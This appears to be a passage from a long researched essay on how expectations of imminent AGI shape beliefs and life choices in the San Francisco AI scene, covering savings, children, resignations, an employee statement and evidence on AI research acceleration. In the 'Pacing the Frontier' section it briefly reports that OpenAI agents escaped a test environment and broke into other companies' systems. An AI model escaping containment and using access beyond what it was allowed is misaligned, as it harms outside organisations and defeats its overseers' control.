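A less famous example is Ted Sanders, who was working at OpenAI in 2023 when he co-wrote a paper arguing that the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 was below 1%. Another is Timothy B. Lee, who doubts that human-level AI is close. He wrote in Understanding AI that he had spoken on a panel at the 2025 Curve conference and joined a role-playing exercise that Kokotajlo ran there. He added that people who thought AI was practically useless were less well represented.

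People have described being mocked or avoided for taking AGI seriously, but first-person accounts from people who expect it late are hard to find, and there seems to be no well-documented case of someone losing a job, a grant or an investment for that view. This is some evidence that the penalty is mild, but not strong evidence, because a rejected applicant rarely learns the reason, and an employee who keeps her doubts to herself leaves no incident to report. Erdil, Karpathy and Lee also had unusual freedom to speak, because Erdil runs his own company, Karpathy could work almost anywhere, and Lee writes his own newsletter. A 24-year-old in her first month at a lab has more to lose, even if the only risk is that her colleagues will think she is slow.

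### Where short timelines still cost something

Sun says colleagues in journalism make fun of anyone who seems to believe in existential risk or to be "buying into the doomer hype" of the AI companies. Senior people in the media have told her that Tarbell fellows, reporters whose fellowships pay them to cover AI, are shills for Anthropic or for a Silicon Valley billionaire. In Washington, she recalls, Politico looked for people in AI policy with ties to fellowships linked to effective altruism and ran stories about them, and others then used the stories to discredit them.

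Sun is a journalist who writes about AI, so she has seen these attitudes firsthand and has a personal stake in them. Most of the hostility she describes is toward fear of catastrophe or particular donors, rather than toward a predicted date for AGI. It is reasonable to ask who pays a reporter. But an editor who hears "AGI by 2029" as company hype is unlikely to carefully separate the forecast from the fear or the donors, and a young reporter who believes the forecast may learn to keep quiet.

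Academics can face something similar, as one PhD student interviewed by Field and colleagues feared. The same forecast can therefore help someone at a San Francisco lab and hurt them in a university department across the bay. People who notice this have a reason to move to where their opinion is normal, and if they do, opinion in both places becomes more uniform.

### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that offers a partial test of the financial explanation. They wrote that AI companies were close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier*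 (2026), an unofficial copy of the signatory list saved that day, has 1,134 names. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total later reached 1,324, including Sutskever, according to Willison.

Lab employees would have little reason to sign if they talked about imminent AGI mainly to raise the value of their shares. The first half of the message, that the product is about to do the work of its own inventors, is good advertising to investors. In the second half, however, the signatories ask governments to prepare a brake, which could one day cost those who signed a great deal of money.

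Signing carried little risk, though. The signatories wanted the option of a pause, but "they don't want a pause," said Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and is quoted in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They weren't defying their employers either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI also published its own supportive statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

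The request also fits the companies' interests better than it first appears. The signatories complained of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, since a company that does so loses ground to its rivals. A rule that binds everyone would keep the leaders ahead and might even protect them from newcomers. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted and wrote that he firmly opposed regulatory capture, in which companies turn regulation to their own advantage.

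Some of the signatories' 70 comments are hard to read as advertising. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, described building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them as "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. Stephen McAleer, who had hinted about superintelligence at OpenAI in January 2025, had since moved to Anthropic and also signed. He gave no explanation in the published comments, but his signature makes it a little less likely that the hint was only hype.

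Other signatories gave reasons that came from their work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models were doing more of the job every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud, who had written his own code a year earlier, no longer wrote any. Outsiders can't easily check these reports, and both men have a financial interest in Anthropic's success. Still, both were describing changes they had seen themselves, which the fundraising explanation leaves out.

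The timing also makes a sales campaign seem less likely. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Pausing training is a far bigger sacrifice for a lab than adding a signature, but this pause was a response to a security failure and is weak evidence of when Altman expects AGI.

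The signatures don't show that the signatories expected AGI soon, either. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt at pacing to a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety testing at Meta, expected superhuman AI "very soon", meaning within three to ten years. The later end of his range is 2036, about the same as the forecast that had made Karpathy sound like a pessimist nine months earlier.

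Of the 1,134 people on the first day's list, 267, almost a quarter, withheld their names even though their own executives had endorsed the request. They may value their privacy, or have feared strangers online more than their managers. Still, their reluctance suggests that people with less popular opinions about AI may be even less willing to put their names to them.

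## Savings, degrees, children and moves planned around AGI

Lab employees risked little by signing a statement, but other people in and around the scene have given up salaries, shares or degrees because of what they expect from AI. Some of them were at the October 2026 picnic between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Matthew Khoriaty had turned down an Amazon job paying nearly $200,000 a year for an AI safety fellowship at a third of the pay. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents work together, told Marketplace that she was questioning her plans to get a PhD.

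Elliot Callender, the protester, had also recalculated everyday risks. He said he now uses crosswalks while cars are still coming, because saving 10 seconds is worth a one-in-100-million chance of being hit, though it wouldn't be if he had a lot more time left.

Callender's arithmetic is correct given his own numbers. Someone with 50 years to live has about 1.6 billion seconds left, so a one-in-100-million chance of death loses them 16 seconds on average, which is more than the 10 seconds they save by stepping in front of a moving car. With five years left, the average loss is less than two seconds. The break-even point is about 32 years. But the result depends heavily on a probability that Callender presumably guessed. If stepping in front of moving cars is ten times as dangerous as he thinks, it saves time on average only for someone who expects to die within about three years.

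### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher. He wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied, "Jacob is correct here."

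Anthropic's shares vest after six months, so Coxon left two months too early to keep any. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and would profit if investors became more excited about AI in general. But someone trying to raise the price of those shares would probably not warn publicly that AI might kill everyone.

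Calculation alone does not easily explain why he left when he did. If he thought a catastrophe was possible by 2030, he could have stayed two more months and then spent the money on preventing it. He may have found the work unbearable, or thought that people would be more likely to believe him if he left with nothing.

Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon's post revealed no non-public information and no specific wrongdoing. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners.

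Steven Adler, a safety researcher, had announced a similar departure from OpenAI in January 2025. He wrote on X that when he thought about where to raise a future family, or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would last that long. Fortune (2025) quotes his argument that the labs are "stuck in a really bad equilibrium", because even if one lab acts responsibly, others can cut corners to catch up.

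### The permanent underclass

Khoriaty and Coxon gave up money, but many others in the scene are trying to make as much as possible before AGI arrives. They fear falling into a "permanent underclass", the same fear that draws young workers to the labs. The phrase began as a kind of inside joke in San Francisco, according to City Journal. Jasmine Sun wrote in The New York Times that the theory behind it is that people have a limited time to build wealth before AI and robots can fully replace human labor.

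Today, someone with no savings can catch up by saving part of their wages. If machines did all work more cheaply than people, wages would disappear and only owners of shares, land or data centers would have an income. Suppose one person enters that world with $1 million and another with $10,000, and both earn 5% a year. If neither spends anything, after 30 years they have $4.3 million and $43,000, so the first is still 100 times as rich. In practice, the second person would have spent the money on food and rent long before then.

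The theory assumes that AI makes nearly all human labor worthless and that governments let the owners keep the proceeds. Either assumption could be wrong. A commenter on *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* expects consumer goods to become far cheaper, though land and rent would probably stay expensive. The commenter also thinks most readers don't have time to save enough to live on before AGI arrives.

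In May 2026, Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, wrote on X that roughly 10,000 people who had worked for companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia could now retire. He wrote that people making less than $500,000 could work "their whole life and never get there" (*Is 500k in SF the permanent underclass*, 2026).

This fear can justify either frantic work or quitting. A founder who thinks the chance to get rich will end in 2029 has a reason to give up her weekends for three years. An engineer on $150,000 who believes Das might conclude that overtime won't save him, and go traveling while he can. Both expect the same future, so it is hard to infer people's timelines from their working hours, especially since founders also worked through the night during the dot-com boom without expecting AGI.

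### Leaving university

Joshua Clymer was a sophomore studying math and computer science at Columbia University when he took a gap year in the fall of 2022. By May 2023 he was working at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and didn't think he would go back. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reports that he saw a very high chance of AI replacing most jobs in the next two decades. He wanted to work on AI safety while he could still help and while the job still existed. One of his officemates had left a computer science program at Stanford for similar reasons.

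A degree takes up a larger share of a shorter career. Two more years at Columbia would be a twentieth of a 40-year career but a tenth of a 20-year one. That is a real but modest reason to leave, and it has to be weighed against the risk of looking for work without a degree if AI progress stalls. Clymer was acting on a forecast of 20 years, four times the usual limit for short timelines, so people can leave university over AI without thinking that AGI is imminent.

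### Saving for retirement

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, who was in his late 20s, told Marketplace that he was putting no money into his 401(k), a workplace retirement account. He thought there was a substantial chance of an AI-enabled war or another disaster in the long run, and he wanted access to his money if one happened.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, and his wife, Sharon, had no college fund for their children, then eight and six. They expected AI to become smarter than most humans, so a college savings plan felt absurd. They were taking an extra, very expensive vacation instead. "Most people look at us like we're crazy," Sharon said. Their older child will turn 18 around 2033, so it is too early to tell whether they were right. They admitted they might be wrong, as did everyone else in the article who expected an AI revolution.

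How much people should change their saving depends on how likely they think it is that the money will become useless. Suppose a woman sees a 30% chance of this happening within 30 years, because AI will have either killed everyone or made everyone rich. Invested at 5% a year, $10,000 would grow to about $43,000 in that time, but with a 70% chance of being able to use it, its expected value is about $30,000. A guaranteed return of just under 3.8% would give her the same amount, so the risk lowers her return by about 1.2 percentage points a year, slightly more than the fees many people have paid fund managers while continuing to save.

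Expected value ignores the fact that an extra dollar matters more to someone poor. A simple model takes this into account. Say the woman earns $60,000 a year, will be retired for as many years as she works, and earns no interest. She values every doubling of her spending equally. If she saves *s* dollars a year and has a chance *p* of being able to use them, she should choose *s* to maximize

log(60,000 − *s*) + *p* log(*s*),

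which gives *s* = 60,000 × *p* / (1 + *p*). If she is certain to need the money, she saves $30,000 a year. With a 30% chance that it will be useless, she saves about $24,700. Even with a 90% chance, she saves about $5,500. Real people usually work for longer than they are retired, so these amounts are too high, but they show how gradually saving should fall as the risk rises.

A state pension can make it reasonable to stop saving. If the woman will receive $20,000 a year however much she saves, then under the same model she should save nothing once she puts the chance that her savings will be useless above two-thirds. Few of the forecasts in the scene's surveys would justify that much confidence. A reply to *Rational retirement plans* similarly argues, without algebra, that short timelines might support smaller retirement savings but probably not none, because reaching old age with nothing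 is so bad.

Some people report saving less because they expect AGI sooner. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, a forum thread that began before GPT-4's release, one contributor said they had been aiming to save 70% of their income and were now happy with 30% to 50%. Another had opted out of workplace pensions.

A Roth IRA would partly address Hendrycks's worry about access to his money. Americans fund this type of retirement account with after-tax money and can withdraw their own contributions at any time without tax or penalty. A commenter in the same thread argues that a Roth account is better than an ordinary taxable one even for someone who is certain the world will end by 2030. People who refuse a workplace plan may also lose employer contributions.

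Anyone who fears the permanent underclass should save more and buy shares, because in that future savings are almost the only thing that matters. Whether AGI is a reason to save less therefore depends on what a person thinks will happen after it arrives. Elon Musk, who expects abundance, said in January 2026 that saving for retirement would be irrelevant if his predictions about AI came true (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). The economist Allison Schrager, who calls herself an AI optimist, replied that AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics (*Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, 2026).

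Someone can also expect AGI soon and save exactly as before, so a full retirement account isn't evidence that they doubt it. If they think AGI will leave everyone either dead or rich, their savings matter only if AI turns out to be less important than they expected, so they may as well plan for that.

### Children and moves

Nikola Jurkovic helped write the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*. In 2025 he published *Mourning a life without AI*, an essay subtitled "I won't get to raise a family because of AGI". He had looked at his only pair of winter boots and thought he would probably never buy another. He put the chance of superintelligence in his lifetime at about 85% and his p(doom) at about two-thirds.

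A commenter objected that he should have written that he didn't *want* to raise a family, because she thought he had a better than 90% chance of being able to if he tried. Their disagreement was more about AI than about parenthood. She gave superintelligence only about a 1% chance of arriving within 20 years, while he thought it more likely than not that AI would kill everyone within 19.

Other people with similar expectations have made the opposite choice. In *Is the AI timeline too short to have children*, someone who had worked for about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, was having a child that year despite belonging to "the doomiest of doom-forecasters". This parent thought a childhood was worth having even if it was cut short, but conceded that people who expect a disaster in two years might not want to spend that time pregnant or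 with an infant, because the first years are the hardest for parents.

Short timelines can also be a reason to hurry. Another reply in the thread advised anyone who wants children to have them soon, because older children need less attention and a period of rapid change might demand a lot of it. One commenter on Jurkovic's essay planned to wait until after the singularity, when the world would be safer for a child. The same belief can lead people to have children now, later or never, and what they already wanted probably influences which option they find persuasive. A commenter on the same essay was not having a family for practical reasons, being busy and unable to afford much childcare.

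A contributor to the thread on shorter timelines put off having a second child indefinitely after their timelines "collapsed" in 2020, though they and their wife really wanted one. They were also spending two-thirds of their time in San Francisco while their wife and child were in Boston. If they had still expected AGI to be 30 years away, as they did in 2019, they would probably have settled in Boston, even if their work suffered somewhat.

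Such a move can reinforce the belief that led to it, because it puts the person among others who made the same choice. One parent in the thread about children warned that people who spend time in the community's online spaces mostly get their sense that "everyone [is] freaking out" from each other, without any new evidence.

### How common such choices are

There seem to be no survey data on how many people in the scene have changed their savings, studies or family plans because of AGI. The closest thing is a poll that Business Insider ran in its newsletter after Musk's remark. Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement* reports that about 200 readers responded and that only 6% said they weren't worried about retirement and would let AI handle the future. The respondents chose to take part, and few of them are likely to build AI for a living.

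Forum threads probably make these changes look more common than they are. *How has internalising a post-AGI world affected your current choices?* asked mainly for replies from people who expected AGI soon and had made noteworthy changes to their lives. Someone who expected AGI in 2030 but still paid into a pension had little reason to reply. Many people also post in several such threads, so readers can easily count the same person twice.

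In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a Londoner called tobyj remembers meeting an AI safety researcher at a party in the summer of 2022. The researcher said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, because they all doubted they would need it. The title exaggerates his account, since a minimum pension is still a pension. The first person to reply to the post said that they put money in their pension.

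The anecdote made tobyj wonder for the next few weeks whether to save less. He had learned nothing new about AI at the party, except that some people who worked on it were prepared to act on their fears.

Many Americans in their late 20s save nothing for retirement, and many couples in expensive cities put off having children. To find out how much belief in imminent AGI affects these choices, researchers would need to compare people in the scene with people of the same age and income in, say, Seattle or New York, rather than just count the choices.

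### Whether sacrifice strengthens belief

Making a sacrifice may change what a person believes. Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and that they try to reduce it. Someone who has given up $130,000 a year to work on AI safety would find it painful to conclude that AI is decades from being dangerous. Since she can't get the money back, she could reduce the discomfort by judging the evidence for long timelines more harshly.

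The psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills tested a version of this idea in 1959. They invited college women to join a discussion group about sex. Some first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, while others took a mild test or none. All of them then listened to a discussion that Aronson and Mills had made as dull as possible. The women who had taken the embarrassing test rated the discussion more highly than the others did. Psychologists call this effort justification. An intern who gave up a degree to join an AI safety group might overrate the group in the same way.

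The most famous evidence for dissonance is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group led by Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Some members had quit their jobs or given away possessions. According to the book, when no flood came, Martin announced that the group's faith had prevented it, and members who had avoided publicity began seeking converts. Critics of the AI scene sometimes cite the story to predict that believers will become more fervent if AGI doesn't arrive on time.

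In 2025 Thomas Kelly challenged the book in "Debunking *When Prophecy Fails*", published in the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences*. Using newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive, he argues that the group had been seeking converts well before the date, and that it soon fell apart and gave up its beliefs when the prophecy failed. He also accuses the researchers of influencing events by fabricating psychic messages and, in Riecken's case, acting as a spiritual authority within the group. Martin did go on to lead spiritual groups for decades, so at least her interest in messages from other worlds survived. But if Kelly is right, the case is a poor guide to how people react to a failed prediction.

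The laboratory evidence is also weaker than it once seemed. In a standard dissonance experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion. According to the theory, their opinion should shift more if they feel free to refuse. When 39 laboratories repeated this experiment in a study published in 2024, they found no clear difference between those who felt free to refuse and those who didn't. Writing the essay still shifted opinions, but the lack of a clear difference casts doubt on Festinger's explanation.

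A person may become more convinced after making a sacrifice for simpler reasons than the sacrifice itself. Khoriaty, for example, will spend his fellowship with people who study AI risk, and he may come to agree with them more because he likes them or because he learns something.

If dissonance were the main explanation, the people who had given up the most should be the slowest to move their forecasts later. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep his shares. His median date for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. By that November he was publicly saying around 2030, though still very uncertain, even though critics were sure to mock him for the change. But he had risked the money for the freedom to criticize OpenAI, which would be valuable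 whenever AGI arrived, so a later date did not make his sacrifice pointless. Someone who had decided not to have children because of AGI would probably find it harder to accept that it was 30 years away.

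## Selection, social influence or shared evidence

Someone who stops paying into a pension because of AGI has usually both read about AI and spent time with people who expect AGI soon, so her decision doesn't show which convinced her. The cause is also unclear for the scene as a whole. Short timelines could be common there because people who already hold them move in, because residents persuade or pressure one another, or because everyone there is responding to the same evidence.

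### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Forecasts on arrival | Forecasts after a year | Comparable people elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already early | Much the same | Later dates, partly because believers have left |
| Social influence | Like those of people who stayed away | Closer to the local view, even without news about AI | Keep their dates, even with the same information |
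| Shared evidence | Depend on what each person has seen | Earlier after strong results, later after weak ones | Move just as far once they see the same results |

People who leave the scene can also help distinguish social influence from shared evidence. If influence explains why they expect AGI soon, their predicted dates should move later once they live among people who rarely mention it, whereas if evidence explains it, moving away should make little difference.

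All three explanations can apply to the same person. Suppose a student in Ohio reads about AI's progress in coding and concludes that AGI will probably arrive by 2032. She moves to San Francisco because of this, and after a year of going to dinners there, she says 2029. She based her original forecast on evidence, and her move is an example of selection. Social influence may explain why her forecast is now three years earlier.

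When someone's housemate shows her a new AI test result, it is hard to separate the effect of the evidence from social influence. If she would have changed her forecast just as much after finding the result on a stranger's blog, the evidence explains the change. If she changes it more because she wants the housemate's respect, the extra change is due to social influence.

### Two histories with the same result

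Suppose 200 people in a population of 1,000 believe AGI is near, and 100 of the 1,000 move to San Francisco. If 80 of those who move are already believers and nobody changes their mind, 80% of the scene believes AGI is near. If people move at random instead, only 20 of the 100 are believers when they arrive, but the share still reaches 80% if 60 of the others convert over the next year. A survey of the scene at that point would give the same result in both cases.

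Surveying the people who stayed behind is of limited help. They include 120 believers in the first history and 180 in the second, but a researcher who finds 180 can't conclude that anyone converted unless she knows that there were 200 believers at the start. If there had been 260, and 80 of them had moved along with 20 nonbelievers, she would also find 180, even though nobody had converted. She can distinguish these cases only with a record of what people believed before the move.

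Even that record doesn't show whether social influence or evidence changed people's minds. The 60 converts may have given in to their neighbors, or they may have taken jobs where they watched new models improve. The researcher would also need a similar group that saw the same models while living elsewhere. If three-quarters of the doubters in that group also changed their minds, the neighbors probably had no effect.

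In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described a general version of this difficulty, which he called the reflection problem. Someone who sees a person and their reflection move together, but knows nothing about mirrors, can't tell which one makes the other move. Similarly, the average opinion in a group house may affect each resident's opinion, but it is also made up of the residents' opinions.

A simple model shows why more data of the same kind doesn't help. Let *y* be a resident's percentage chance of AGI by 2030, *m* the average of *y* in her house, *x* her years of work in AI, and *X* the average of *x* in her house. Ignoring chance differences between residents,

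*y* = *a* + *bm* + *cx* + *dX*.

Here *b* is the influence of her housemates' opinions and *c* is the effect of her own experience. The last term, *dX*, covers anything else that goes with living among experienced people, including the possibility that their houses attract residents who were readier to believe in AGI from the start. Averaging the equation over the house gives *m* = (*a* + (*c* + *d*)*X*) / (1 − *b*). Putting this back into the equation gives

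*y* = *a* / (1 − *b*) + *cx* + [(*bc* + *d*) / (1 − *b*)]*X*.

A survey can estimate *c* and the number in square brackets, but many combinations of *b* and *d* produce the same number. If both estimates are 2, they could result from strong influence without selection (*b* = 0.5, *d* = 0) or from selection without influence (*b* = 0, *d* = 2). *d* could also include the effect of shared evidence, if houses full of experienced people get to see newer models.

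Following people over time is better than taking a snapshot, but it can still mislead, as the statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in a 2011 paper. The paper begins with a parent's question: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? You might jump because your friend inspired you, because you became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because the bridge was collapsing under you both. If an unrecorded trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do later, friends can grow more alike in a way that looks just like social influence.

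People who move to San Francisco may already be more inclined to trust trend lines. Two engineers in Denver might both expect AGI in 2040, but only the one who trusts trend lines moves to San Francisco. A year later, after new results come out, she expects it in 2031 while her friend still says 2040. Because they started with the same forecast, it would look as if the city changed her mind, but she would have reacted the same way to those results in Denver. Knowing what people believed before they moved is therefore necessary but not always enough to tell whether the city influenced them.

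### Evidence from inside the community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues came close to an ethnography of the scene's safety wing in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They examined four ways the community produces and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might discover AI safety on a forum, get career advice from people who take it seriously, and later publish a forecast that attracts another student.

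Both selection and influence operate in this loop, but the study doesn't measure how much either changes when people expect AGI. Similar loops exist outside AI safety, and this one would be a reason to doubt the community's conclusions only if the community ignored contrary results.

Personal accounts support different explanations. Katja Grace was introduced to the subject by an acquaintance in San Francisco, which fits social influence. Two other accounts fit selection better. Cecilia Callas was already frightened of AI when she moved back to the city, and the parent with shorter timelines began dividing their time between San Francisco and Boston because of those timelines.

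It is hard to find a clear account of someone who moved to the Bay Area and then came to expect AGI sooner, with both forecasts written down at the time. Memory is a poor substitute for written records because people tend to recall their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. An engineer who said 2045 before moving may remember having said 2035, which would make social influence look like selection.

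Influence also depends on what people *think* their peers believe, and they can be badly wrong about it. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and its results cover 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement in a list, then guessed what percentage of their peers would agree.

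One statement was that scaling up existing techniques with the computing power and data that could exist this century would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% agreed, but respondents guessed on average that 47% would, the largest error in the survey. The few respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the highest average error.

If opinion at the labs resembled this, an engineer might say 2028 because he thinks all his colleagues do, while many of them privately expect AGI later and say 2028 for the same reason. But the researchers in the survey guessed correctly that the field was divided over whether recent work was a significant step toward AGI. About 57% agreed that it was. The survey also predates most of the progress that people now argue about, and Michael and colleagues thought it over-represented Twitter users. There seems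 to be no similar survey of what lab staff think their colleagues' timelines are.

### Beliefs that supply purpose

In *AI Techies!*, a Noahpinion post from early in the boom that followed ChatGPT, the economics writer Noah Smith describes a young subculture of perhaps a few thousand people, some of whom he met at a party with a room called the "Church of GPT". They tended to believe that the boom was just beginning, that AI would replace most jobs, that AGI might be malign, and that making AI friendly to humans was crucial. Smith writes that any of these ideas may be largely true or largely false, but that they appeal to people because they motivate them and provide "a sense of purpose, uniqueness, and specialness".

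If he is right, people have a reason to go where the beliefs are common and to keep those beliefs once there, so his argument supports both selection and social influence. He was friendly to his hosts but didn't think they were building a god.

A sense of purpose explains general excitement about AI better than it explains belief in a particular date. None of the four beliefs on Smith's list includes a date. An engineer who expects AGI in 2030 can feel that her work this year is decisive, but if she expected it next month, she might feel that nothing she does matters. Skeptics can also find purpose in protecting the public from hype.

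### The case for shared evidence

The simplest explanation is that AI has been improving very quickly and people who follow it closely have noticed. One measure of this improvement is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write that in 2023 the best systems could only complete AI research tasks that take an expert seconds. They now complete tasks that take hours to days.

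*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* estimates that AI capabilities double roughly every four months. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles at that rate, AI will go from doing a day's work to doing a month's work, about 170 hours, in around a year and a half. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

The trend also shows up in ordinary work at the labs. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. These estimates suggest a 50% time horizon of about two or three hours on OpenAI's own research. That is short compared with the most impressive demonstrations, but success rates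 that double or nearly triple in seven months are a good reason to expect further improvement.

*Handoff* reports that Anthropic rated Claude as having "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

Capability indices combine the results of many benchmarks into one score, so a breakthrough on a single test affects them less. In November 2026, many forecasters moved their predictions earlier because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's version of Epoch AI's index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80%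 of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report or see the unredacted version, explains that doubling the pace of AI progress would be a bigger change than it sounds. Progress comes from more computing power and better software, and AI is speeding up only the software. If software normally provides a fraction *f* of progress, software progress must become 1 + 1/*f* times as fast to double the overall pace. That is 3 times as fast if *f* is a half and 2.5 times if *f* is two-thirds, the range that Cotra (2026) considers reasonable in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She widens it to between two and three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

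Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labor, so making software improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labor. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies the labor of Anthropic's researchers by about ten. People outside San Francisco can check this reasoning and dispute its assumptions.

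The next step in the argument is that the acceleration could feed itself. Economists describe this with a number *r*, roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort put into it doubles. If AI does all the research and *r* is above 1, each improvement arrives sooner than the last. If *r* is below 1, progress slows because new ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. Chan and colleagues report historical estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

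Only three of the paper's 22 authors list an affiliation with OpenAI or Anthropic. Others work in Toronto, Montreal, Oxford and Cambridge, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers. Coauthors are not a random sample, and several work on AI risk professionally. Still, pressure from housemates in the Bay Area can't explain why a professor in Montreal thinks AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years.

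People inside the scene have also changed their minds when results surprised them. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A year earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to a later date. A group that only repeated its members' beliefs back to them would have trouble changing its views in both directions.

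### Evidence for slower progress

The same sources contain good reasons for doubt. According to Infobae, METR warns that Anthropic's index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate real improvement. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025, the basis for comparison, may have been unusually slow. METR's wider range for the acceleration runs from 1.3 to 3 times. At the lower end, Anthropic would be making 16 months of progress a year, which is impressive but much less than two years.

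Outsiders also can't check the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the details could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Independent checking seems to be rare in related research as well. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten AI alignment papers and found none that cited independent verification of its main claim, though this was a pilot in which one person judged all the papers.

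Mowshowitz believes progress is accelerating, but he concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise the same pace as before. OpenAI's internal figures also show little acceleration. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on its version of Epoch's index since August 2025. Epoch's figure for the frontier since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so OpenAI's pace is about 17% higher.

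AI also does some parts of research better than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write software for running models. Researchers told the company that the central ideas behind its recent Astra models still came mostly from people. TechRadar points out that an increase in measurable research activity doesn't by itself show that science is progressing faster. If an agent runs ten times as many experiments, most of them may be ones that weren't worth a person's time.

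A shortage of computing power could also stop the feedback loop. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the labs knows whether experiments need to grow that much.

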